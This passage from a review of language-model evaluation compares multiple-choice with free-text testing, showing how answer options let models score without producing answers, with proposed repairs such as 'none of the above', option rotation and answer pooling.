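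A correlation across people also does not show that choosing and producing are the same ability, or that changing one would change the other. Students usually acquire both by studying the subject, but a developer can train a model in ways that affect only one. In *BizCompass*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama3-8B, on a collection of financial instructions. Its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 51.2% on finance questions with a single correct option, and from 14.6% to 27.0% on those with several. Its scores for free-text answers, on a scale where the best models come close to 5, rose by 0.04 or less. Another training collection slightly lowered the scores in every format. The free-text questions differed from the multiple-choice ones, so this is not a clean comparison of formats, but it shows that multiple-choice scores can improve substantially while free-text scores barely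 change.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested people and models in both formats on a text version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which a person works out the missing cell of a three-by-three grid from the patterns in its rows and columns. The cells contain strings of characters, and the participant either picks the missing string from eight options or writes it. Nine people per format averaged 43.0% with options and 44.4% without. Similar scores make sense for this kind of task, because a person who has found the rules can usually write the answer, and one who has not gets little help from the options. But individual scores varied so much (standard deviations of 17 and 18 points) that a study this small could easily miss a ten-point gap.

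Without answer options, GPT-5's score rose from 54.0% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56.0% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast's from 69.0% to 55.5%. The researchers had switched off reasoning for Claude and Grok on this test because they otherwise used up their output limit. Only GPT-5 could therefore work through the rules before writing a string, which may explain the opposite results better than any difference in ability.

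### Recognising authors without being able to name them

When a model can choose an answer but not produce it, it may have stored the answer and failed to retrieve it. Psychologists have a similar account of human memory, the generate-recognise theory, which John Anderson and Gordon Bower helped develop in 1972. In this theory, a person recalling a name must first think of a candidate and then recognise it as correct. If the name is on a list, the person only has to recognise it.

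Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, tested this idea with 9,108 scientific papers. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title and year and asked who wrote it. The names it gave overlapped with the true ones by less than 2% on average for papers with at most two citations, and by about 64% for the most cited papers. They then asked it to choose between the true list of authors and three other teams of the same size from the same field. On the least cited papers, its accuracy was 79% after correction for chance, where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy 100%. With four options, that normally means choosing correctly about 84% of the time.

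The researchers conclude that the model mostly failed to retrieve knowledge it had. But it may instead have chosen well by knowing which people work on which topics. It could, for example, pick the only team of cancer researchers for a paper on tumours without knowing who wrote it. Two of the researchers' results make this plausible. They searched two large open collections of training text and found that papers with so few citations hardly appear there, although GPT-4o's training data may differ. When they replaced an author in the distractors with someone who had worked with the first author, recognition fell, though it stayed far above chance.

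### A model that can still choose but no longer answer

A cleaner test is to take questions that a model can answer in both formats, damage the model and ask the same questions again. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Benchmark Illusion* by pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, or weights, to reduce the computing resources it needs. They used the WANDA method to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and did not retrain it. They took 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a multilingual collection, and each question came with a passage to read.

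The model answered each question with three levels of support:

1. It wrote an answer without seeing any options.
2. It wrote an answer after seeing the correct answer and three distractors.
3. It wrote nothing, and a program recorded the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

Pruning hurt the model less when it had more support. As a share of the accuracy each format had to lose, the average drop was 0.21 without options, 0.10 with options shown and 0.05 when the program compared probabilities. Showing options helped only if they included the right answer. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 46.9% without options, 42.2% with only distractors and 75.8% with the right answer included.

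Of the Swahili questions that the original model had answered correctly in both multiple-choice and free-text form, 39% became recognition-only after pruning, meaning that the model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. The share was 35% in Arabic, 34% in Russian, 50% in Bengali and 12% in English. Overall free-text accuracy in English fell by only 1.1 percentage points, so the pruned model presumably also got some questions right that the original had missed, and a stable overall score can hide such changes.

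Wen and colleagues then checked how highly the model had ranked the correct answers it failed to write. The model used greedy decoding, which means it wrote the most probable token at each step. On recognition-only items, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among the 151,936 tokens the model could have written, so typically only two or three tokens ranked above it. On questions that the original model had already got wrong, the median rank was 17.

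An answer that is only slightly less likely than the model's first choice should appear if the model gets more attempts. The researchers therefore had it write ten answers to each of 100 questions per language, sampling tokens according to their probabilities. Pruning had lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a correct answer among the ten attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. A single worked example in the prompt also reduced the loss from pruning, from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Repeated sampling is useful only with a reliable way to check the answers, though, because a user does not know which of the ten attempts is right.

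Ten attempts recovered the right answer to 30% of the questions that the pruned model had failed with greedy decoding. The rate was 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali, the language with the largest share of recognition-only items. For Bengali, there is therefore little support for the idea that the right answer was only slightly less likely than the one the model gave.

The results also varied with the model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini had even more recognition-only items than Qwen3-8B. But in Qwen models smaller than 8 billion parameters, pruning harmed multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as free-text accuracy, and the models often lost the ability to choose the answer too. Size alone cannot explain the difference, since Phi-3-mini is also small.

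Two features of the design probably enlarge the gap. First, the distractors were answers to other questions, so the right option was often likely to be the only one that appeared in the passage. The researchers repeated the test with distractors spelled more like the right answer and found almost the same share of recognition-only items, but these distractors also came from other questions. Second, a free-text answer counted only if it contained the reference answer word for word. In the researchers' example, the reference answer for when the Azores were discovered is "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which is less precise but consistent with it, and the program marked it wrong. Some of the answers that the model supposedly could no longer produce may have been marked wrong for the same reason.

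### Inside a model that picks a letter

With open models, researchers can also look at what is active in the network when it chooses an answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three models 60 descriptions of patients and asked how urgently each patient needed care. In one version, the description ended with four options, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department, and the model had to reply with a letter. The other version had no options, and the model replied freely. Two language models graded the free replies.

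The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, was right on 55.0% of cases with options and 71.7% in free text. Gemma 3 12B did better with options, scoring 81.7% against 71.7% in free text. Qwen3-8B also did worse in free text, by 6.7 percentage points, though with 60 cases that difference could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B's trouble with options depended on which letter each option was given. When the researchers tried all the other ways of assigning the four letters, its accuracy averaged 69.8%.

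They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate signals called features, many of which respond to one kind of content. In each model, they identified three features that respond to medical text. These features were active while the model processed the patient's description, but in all 60 cases they were inactive at the last token before the model gave its letter. In the two Gemma models, features that were most active on the answer instructions accounted for more than 91% of the measured direct influence on the choice of letter, while the medical features accounted for none of it.

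Another measurement suggests that the models were still processing information about the patient and not just responding to the format. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the patient needed emergency care. The table gives the probability that the classifier ranked an emergency above a non-emergency, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | While reading the description | Before the letter | Before a free reply |
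|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The signal was weaker just before the answer in both formats, so this alone cannot explain why their results differed. After that point, a model writing a free reply can refer back to the description with each new token, whereas a model that must answer with a letter has to choose immediately.

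The close match between formats during reading is also less informative than it looks. These models process text from left to right, so options placed after the description could not affect how the models read it. The evidence about the choice of answer is only correlational. When the researchers suppressed or strengthened the features associated with the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most two of its 60 answer letters changed.

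## How answer options let a model score without knowing the answer

A list of options gives a model information that an open-ended question does not. The list contains the right answer, and the wrong answers offer clues to what the examiner had in mind. A model that could not have written the right answer can use this information to choose it in four main ways.

### Four routes to credit

Some options stand out whatever the question is. The medical item offers 9%, 81%, 90% and 91%. Three are high and one is low, so a model that picks the odd one out answers correctly without reading about the disease. Chandak and colleagues give a real example from MMLU-Pro, a question about which cell components bacteria lack. The right option names six components, and each of the nine wrong ones names three.

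A model can use partial knowledge to eliminate wrong options without knowing the answer. It may know that the detection rate is not the probability of illness and so rule out 90%. If it also recognises 91% as the share of healthy people who test negative, two options remain, and a random guess between them is right half the time, whereas the same knowledge would score nothing in free text.

A model can also work backward, assuming an option is right and checking whether it fits the figures. Of 1,000 people, 9 are ill and test positive. If they made up 90% of all positives, there would be 10 positives and only one false alarm, but the question's figures give 89. If they made up 9%, there would be 100 positives and 91 false alarms, which is close. For this item, working backward takes nearly as much understanding as the calculation. On other questions it is often much easier. For example, someone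 who cannot solve an equation can still test four proposed solutions by substituting them.

Finally, a model can pick the option nearest to its own wrong result. If it divides the 9 true positives by the 89.1 false positives instead of by all 98.1 positives, it gets 10.1%. That would be wrong as a free-text answer, but the nearest option is 9%, which is correct. This works only when the mistake does not lead to a distractor. A model that mistakes the 90% detection rate for the answer will find 90% among the options and choose it.

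In another MMLU-Pro item that Chandak and colleagues discuss, two of these routes lead to different options. The task is to find the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The expected answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. It is also the only one of the ten options without a unit, so a model could choose it for that reason alone. Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas only, got 2.88 J/K, and chose the closest option, 3.2 J/K.

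### Choosing without the question

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option with the question removed, to measure how well a model can score from the options alone. They then tested it on items it had not seen. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half the test items and tested on the other half. The last column of the table shows the model's gain over chance as a share of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

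| Benchmark | Chance level | Options only | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro did worse than MMLU on this measure, although it has more options per question. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the distractors GPT-4-Turbo wrote for it are the cause, because other benchmarks with machine-written options had the same weakness.

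These results show that right options differ detectably from wrong ones, but not that a model taking the normal test uses the difference. The trained model had learned from many items from the same benchmark with the correct answers marked, which a model under test should not have seen. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can read the question may not need such clues.

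Some recent models score well without special training, even when they aren't shown the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used four-option items from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Simple clues helped little on these items; always choosing the longest option, for example, would score 27.8%. A model's preference for one position can also be mistaken for insight. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, but it answered A on 92% of items, and that habit alone would score 28.7%. Ovcharov therefore corrected for each model's preference by moving the right answer through all four positions, so that a model whose choice does not depend on the content of the options averages exactly 25%.

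After this correction, 14 of 18 models scored within about 3 percentage points of chance. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24 points above, even though Ovcharov had removed the items that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could usually answer without seeing the question.

The options in this exam are complete legal statements, which may explain the result. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a distractor replaces "minor" with "various". The right option follows the wording of Ukraine's civil code, so a model that knows the code can recognise it without seeing the question. This takes legal knowledge, but it is not the same as answering the question. The same test gave results at chance on LEXam, a legal benchmark with options such as "i and iii" that refer to statements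 in the question.

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, argue for a different cause: that models saw the test items during training. They tested 17 models with public weights. Without the questions, Qwen2-72B chose the right option on 48.8% of MMLU items. Its score fell to 35.3% when the researchers replaced the distractors with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. After they trained Llama 2 7B on items from 15 MMLU subjects, its options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others.

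Memorising items can therefore produce the effect, but the training experiment does not show that it did so in the other models. Replacing the distractors also removes contrasts between the options and makes the missing question harder to guess, and either of these changes could explain Qwen2-72B's lower score. The smaller rise on the other 15 subjects suggests that Llama also learned some general differences between right and wrong options. Ovcharov looked for signs that models had memorised the Ukrainian items and found none.

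### How much the options add

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the formats using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They gave models the options without the question, the question with its options, and the question alone. In other versions, they showed the options only after the model had reasoned about the question, or replaced one option with "none of the above". They removed questions that refer to their options, such as those beginning "Which of the following".

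Their measure of exploitation compares accuracy with options, A_MC, and accuracy in free text, A_FT, on questions with k options:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The expression in square brackets is the score of a model that chooses correctly whenever it can produce the answer and otherwise guesses blindly. Suppose a model scores 0.90 with four options and 0.70 in free text. Blind guessing on the remaining 30% of questions would add 0.30/4 = 0.075, for a total of 0.775. E is then 0.90 − 0.775 = 0.125. Blind guessing therefore accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 20-point format gap, and the model gained the other 12.5 in some other way.

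The formula may overcorrect for guessing. A model that wrongly calculates 90% in the medical item finds that figure among the options and has no reason to guess. If the distractors match common mistakes like this one, guessing adds less than the formula assumes, and E understates what the options contributed.

Raman and colleagues report that all models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with options than without. The difference was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, cannot have gained that much, because it scored 77.34% in free text. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, which limits E. E cannot exceed (1 − A_FT) × (k − 1)/k, or 0.17 for o3 on four-option questions. A low E for a strong model may therefore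 only mean that it had little room to improve. This partly explains why the three reasoning models with the highest E had fewer than 14 billion parameters.

Surface differences cannot account for most of the gain, because the best model, Qwen3 32B, scored only 13 points above chance when given the options alone. The rest depended on having both the question and the options, which elimination and working backward require. These methods take several steps, and reasoning models can work through them before answering. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually try to solve a problem first and, if their result is not among the options, try again or check the options one by one. Without the options, a model would not have this sign that it had made a mistake.

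Picking the nearest option explained about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, compared with 86% for Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model. The 2026 version of the study, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often a misleading clue to its mistake. In the entropy question, for example, an examiner who saw only the choice of 3.2 J/K would look for an error that leads to 3.2.

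Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from the instructions. According to the main text, all models reasoned before choosing an option, but the printed prompt for questions with options limits the response to a single letter. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, the other models could not reason about the options before answering.

Answer options can also lower a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models improved substantially when researchers removed the options from HiToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. With the options present, the models often stopped reasoning step by step and looked for ways to justify one of them. Qwen3-8B without reasoning, however, fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

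### How much of the gap is a marking problem

Raman and colleagues graded free-text answers with a program that applies fixed rules. Whenever the program rejected a correct answer, the answer options looked more helpful than they were. The researchers kept only questions whose reference answers the program could process, but a model may still write the right answer in a form the program doesn't recognize.

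Their published code first tries to compare two numbers, after rounding the reference answer to as many decimal places as the model gave. If that fails, it checks whether two mathematical expressions are exactly equal. It has no step for recognising a paraphrase. Suppose the reference answer to the medical question is 0.0917. The code would accept 0.092 but reject 0.09174, which is more accurate than the reference, and 10/109, which is exact. It would also accept 0.1, which is too lenient.

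If the program in the worked example had wrongly rejected even one in ten correct answers, the true free-text accuracy would be 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78, and E would fall by almost half, from 0.125 to about 0.067. However, the gaps Raman and colleagues found are too large to explain easily in this way. For a model that scored 90% with options and 55% without, E would be zero only if the program had rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

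Evidence from mathematics, where programs can mark answers reliably, also suggests that much of the gap is real. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B competition problems in both formats. In 85% of the cases where the results differed, the model was right in multiple choice but wrong in free text. Some of those correct choices were presumably lucky guesses.

Options can also help a model that knows the answer, by showing what kind of answer the examiner wants. "Not very" would be a fair reply to the medical item's "how likely", but the options show that the examiner expects a percentage. E counts this help as exploitation too.

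### What models write when the question is missing

Researchers have often treated a model's success without seeing the question as a sign of shallow guessing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) checked this by reading the reasoning that models wrote when given only the answer options. They gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the questions. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

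Balepur and colleagues found that reasoning helped less when the question was missing. It significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the question present, but in only 15 without it, and longer reasoning added very little. This seems to conflict with Raman and colleagues' finding that every reasoning model did better than every other model on options alone, but they compared different models, while Balepur and colleagues compared each model with and without reasoning. The reasoning models' lead may have come from greater knowledge as well as from the reasoning.

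The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC items, half of which had led to the right answer. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out statements that were false whatever the question, pointed out patterns and guessed what the question was. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when one model preferred the value 1.5 because it was the only one containing a 5, but such reasoning was more common when the answer was wrong. When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% if it did not. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

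Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one question correctly by using a shallow clue in the options. The question was which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown the options without the question, the model chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle instead.

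A model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer. In one of several checks by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-5 read the reasoning and correctly identified the model's chosen option more than 90% of the time. The reasoning therefore fits the answer, but a model could have written it to justify a choice made on other grounds. A model might also remember the question from training instead of inferring it. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but the researchers could not rule out memorization.

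Whether inferring the question counts as cheating depends partly on the definition. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) count it as legitimate in *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flawed items. They label an item as having a shortcut only if models can solve it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. In their example, the options include a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the question is about recycling, since the other three are hard to dispose of, and choose the can for that reason.

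The second way takes more knowledge, but it still doesn't require the ability that the item is meant to test. A model that saw only the four percentages of the medical item might recognise a textbook puzzle about medical tests and remember that the answer is surprisingly low. But it might be unable to calculate the figure for another disease, and a doctor who needed that figure would not supply four options.

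Inferring the question is also unlikely to raise scores on ordinary tests, where the model can read it. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger examined the models' reasoning on the same items with the question included, no model tried to guess it. The models still recalled facts, eliminated options and looked for patterns. They also used some shallow clues, but usually only after solving the problem.

### Separating the influence of the question from that of the options

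Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, developed a way to estimate how much the options influence a choice when the question is present. Let P(x | Q, C) be the probability that a model gives to option x when it sees the question Q and the options C, and P(x | C) the probability when the question is blank. For the model's two highest-scoring options, x₁ and x₂, they calculate:

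Δ_choice = log P(x₁ | C) − log P(x₂ | C)

Δ_question = [log P(x₁ | Q, C) − log P(x₁ | C)] − [log P(x₂ | Q, C) − log P(x₂ | C)]

Δ_choice is the lead that x₁ already had without the question, and Δ_question is what the question added to that lead. If Δ_choice is larger, the options influenced the decision more than the question did. A model's choice sensitivity is the share of items where this happens. For Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, it was about 20% to 40% when the prompt listed the options and 50% to 60% with the cloze method, which does not list them.

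Cho and colleagues also propose a score that removes the influence of the options, the normalized probability shift by the question (NPSQ):

NPSQ = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

It measures how much the question raises an option's log probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The invented figures below illustrate this for the medical item.

| | 9% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
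| Probability without the question | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the question | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| NPSQ | 0.13 | 0.60 |

Ordinary scoring marks this model correct because 9% has the highest probability. But 9% was already the most probable option before the model was given the question, and adding the question mainly raised the probability of the common mistake, so NPSQ would record the model's answer as 90%.

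When Llama 3.1 8B answered MMLU questions by letter, it got 14% of all items right mainly because of the options and 54% mainly because of the question. The options were therefore the main influence on about a fifth of its right answers. With the cloze method, the options led to a wrong answer on 36% of items and a right one on 16%.

The cloze method can also select an irrelevant answer because its wording is common. Cho and colleagues replaced one distractor in each item of HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, with "Hello, everyone." Under the cloze method, the model chose that phrase 93% of the time, because it has a high probability whatever the question is. With NPSQ, the model almost never chose it.

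NPSQ requires access to a model's probabilities and, like the cloze method, doesn't let the model write out its reasoning. It also doesn't show why a model gives an option a higher probability before the question is included. The cause might be a common phrase, a memorised item, or the kind of legal knowledge that is useful in the Ukrainian exam.

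## Ways to repair multiple-choice tests

Examiners who worry that the answer options influence a model's results can change the test or abandon the format. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that multiple choice should no longer be the standard way to test language models, but they would rather reform it than abandon it.

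### The case for keeping the format

Their main argument is that a program that compares letters gives the same marks whoever runs it. Having people or models judge replies to typical user requests comes closer to real use, but Balepur and colleagues consider it hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game. Chandak and colleagues prefer free text but suggest reporting multiple-choice results as well, because a cleverly worded reply might earn undeserved marks from a model grader but not from a program that compares letters. A model that does well only when another model marks its answers would then look suspicious.

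Some real tasks also consist of choosing, such as deciding which of two answers is better, but they are a small part of what people use models for. Balepur and colleagues estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations were for an evaluation or a comparison, whereas 71% of the tests OpenAI reported for GPT-4 were multiple choice.

Low cost is now a weaker reason to use multiple-choice tests. Grading by comparing letters costs almost nothing, but models write longer replies when they see options. Chandak and colleagues found that, for 17 models, free-text testing cost no more in total, even including the model used for grading.

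A newer argument is that wrong choices contain information, which ordinary marking throws away. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, start from the nominal response model, which R. Darrell Bock published in 1972 for human tests. It gives the probability that a test-taker of ability θ picks option k:

P(k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j θ + c_j)

Here c_k is the option's appeal at average ability (θ = 0), and a_k is how that appeal changes as ability rises. In the medical item, 81% might attract only weak models, while 90% might attract middling ones that can define a detection rate. A model that picks 90% would then get a higher ability estimate than one that picks 81%, although both are wrong. Fei and colleagues added terms for how strongly language models concentrate probability on one option, which answer positions they tend to pick and how they guess on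 hard items.

They fitted this model to answers from 189 language models on 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. On average, knowing which option a model chose gave about twice as much information about its ability as knowing only whether it was right. A ranking of the models based only on their wrong answers nearly matched the ranking from the full data, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Right-or-wrong marks alone did slightly better, at 0.98, and the 0.94 may partly reflect which items a model failed rather than which options it chose. A selection of 41 items was enough to put about 92% of all pairs of models in the same order as the whole collection did.

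The extra information mostly shows how able a model is. It is less useful for diagnosing mistakes, because Raman and colleagues found that the option a model chooses is often a misleading clue to what went wrong. Fei and colleagues also used the probabilities of the option letters with reasoning switched off, which most current tests don't do.

### Better items and penalties for guessing

Some repairs apply to individual test items. Balepur and colleagues recommend the checklists of rules that professional examiners use to catch faults such as ambiguous questions. Their BenchMarker toolkit uses language models to check items against 19 such rules.

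Another tool is the contrast set, which uses the same options for two questions with different answers. For example, the four percentages in the medical item could also be the options for "How likely is a healthy person to test negative?", where the answer is 91%. A model that always picks the odd one out would get only one of the two questions right.

Examiners can also deduct points for wrong answers and let the model leave a question blank. With four options, deducting a third of a point gives a blind guess an average score of zero (1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0). However, the penalty still leaves a reward for elimination, because a model that has ruled out two wrong options gains an average of a third of a point by guessing between the other two (1/2 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3).

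### More distractors

Each added distractor lowers the score a model can get by guessing. In *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, Qwen3 4B scored 75.4% on the MedQA benchmark with one distractor, and 66.3%, 60.7% and 56.3% with two, three and four. Most of this drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. A model that knew 50.8% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 75.4% with one distractor and 60.6% with four. Only about 4 of the 19 points need another explanation, such as a distractor that matches the model's own mistake.

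A model that recognises the answer should lose little accuracy even when the list of options is very long. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose correctly 99.98% of the time with 4 options and 98.98% with 100. But the test used only 30 different targets, which were evidently easy for the model.

Distractors that a model never chooses add little difficulty to a test. *MORABLES* (2025), a test on the morals of fables, cut the options from eight to five by dropping distractors that the model had not chosen before. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 73.1%. The paper concludes that the quality of distractors matters more than their number, but removing options that the model already ignored was unlikely to have a large effect.

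Adding distractors also doesn't reliably remove the shortcuts. When Raman and colleagues showed models only the options and adjusted for chance, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's ten options than from MMLU's four. But two Mistral models gained more, and reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro than other models did from MMLU.

### "None of the above"

One repair is to replace the right answer with "none of the above". A model can then no longer find the right answer by working backward from the options, and it will be wrong if it picks the option nearest to its own result. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions that GPT-4o had judged suitable for this change. Accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, dropped from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, scores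 hardly changed. In one experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score also fell, from 61% to 42%, when "none of the above" was right.

The drop was 18% in college mathematics but 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and check whether it is listed. Ethics questions may ask for the best of several defensible options, and once the best is removed, the second best is a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions. They rejected one that asks for the name of a developed unborn animal, where "an embryo" becomes tempting once "a fetus" is removed.

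This repair also gives models a new way to answer by elimination. If "none of the above" replaces 9% in the medical item, a model that knows only that the probability is low can reject 81%, 90% and 91% and choose the right answer without calculating it.

The score also depends on how readily a model rejects every option. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on items that included "none of the above" as an option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. Accuracy on ordinary items stayed at about 63%. The model seems mainly to have learned to choose "none of the above" more often.

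Raman and colleagues made "none of the above" the right answer in only 1/k of the items, so that models could not score well by always choosing it. DeepSeek R1 70B chose it in 58% of the items where it was right, and was correct 85% of the times it chose it. The change also removed some of the clues in the options. When models saw the options without the question, the reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

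### Judging each option alone

A model that sees one option at a time cannot compare the options or favour one for its position. In one version, the model judges whether each option is correct and passes the item only if it accepts the right one and rejects all the others. Chandak and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% that answer matching gave for its free-text answers. But agreement with rule-based marking of those free-text answers was only 0.43 on Scott's pi, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.97 for answer matching. At these pass rates, a pi of 0.43 means that the one-option-at-a-time test and the rule-based marking disagreed on about 28% of the problems. The average scores were still close because the errors in the two directions almost cancelled out.

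In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had models rate each option from 0 to 100 and counted the highest-rated one as the answer. They tested four small models on 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge. Accuracy rose in only three of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, it rose from 84.5% to 85.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell from 74.3% to 67.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

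Coarse ratings caused some of the trouble. Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly all its ratings in multiples of ten, and on 21% of the MMLU questions a tie-break decided whether its answer was right. The method also fails on options such as "all of the above", which make no sense alone. On the 78 MMLU questions with such options, the models scored 12 to 23 points lower than on the ordinary test.

### Reasoning before the options appear

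An examiner can also have the model work through the question before showing it the options. Raman and colleagues did this and then allowed only a single letter as the reply, which left the model no room to work backward from the options or test them one by one. They found that multiple choice remained a good stand-in for free text in this setup. All but one of the models they could test this way did better when they saw the options from the start, even after correction for clues in the options alone.

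The method works poorly for models that always reason before replying. They can reason again once they see the options, and they did better with this method than on the ordinary test. It also does not stop a model from picking the option closest to its own wrong answer.

Hanna and Feng's version had the model write an answer without seeing the options and then match it to one of them. On MMLU, this changed accuracy by less than 2 points for three of the four models and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 5.8 points. On ARC-Challenge, all four did worse, by between 1 and 7 points. When a program, rather than the model, matched the answers to options by wording and similarity, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 81.8% to 46.7%. Accuracy recovered to 83.4% when the model saw the options while writing, so much of the loss came from answers worded differently from any option.

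### Changing the order of the options

Many models change their answer when the same options appear in a different order. Hanna and Feng moved the options through every position in turn and measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model's choice changed at least once. On MMLU, the flip rate was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also measured how much accuracy varied with the position of the right answer, as a standard deviation in percentage points. The table shows that one measure can improve without the other.

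| Model and method on MMLU | Accuracy | Flip rate | Variation by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary test | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.02 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, options shown later | 81.6% | 12.6% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, options never shown, matched by program | 46.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary test | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 65.6% | 53.3% | 0.81 |

Showing the options later made GPT-4.1 mini's answers more consistent but no more accurate. Reasoning made Llama more accurate and nearly removed its preference for certain positions, but its answers still changed on more than half the questions. In the third row, the model never sees the options, so their order cannot matter. Some of the changes may be unrelated to order, since hosted models do not always give the same answer to the same request.

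The usual repair is to ask each question once for each rotation of the answer options and take the most common choice. This raised accuracy on MMLU by 0.3 to 2.8 points and required four times as many requests. A stricter rule gives credit only if the model is right in every rotation. With four options, a model that guesses at random each time then gets credit for one question in 256 on average, and a model that always answers A gets none. Both rules address the effect of an option's position, but they don't remove clues in its content.

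### Answer pooling

In September 2026, Eltahir and colleagues proposed a repair that needs no new questions or options. They take several questions about the same passage, image or topic, combine all their options into one shuffled list and ask the model to match each question to its answer. The model may use each option only once.

The medical item could share a pool of answers with two others about the same test: how likely an ill person is to test negative (10%), and how likely a person who tests negative is to be ill (0.1%). Then 9% would no longer be the only low figure, and the model would have to match each low figure to its question.

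With N questions and M options in the pool, random matching gets everything right with probability

(M − N)! / M!

For five four-option questions, this is 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about 5 in 10 million. The chance of getting all five right by guessing each one separately is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

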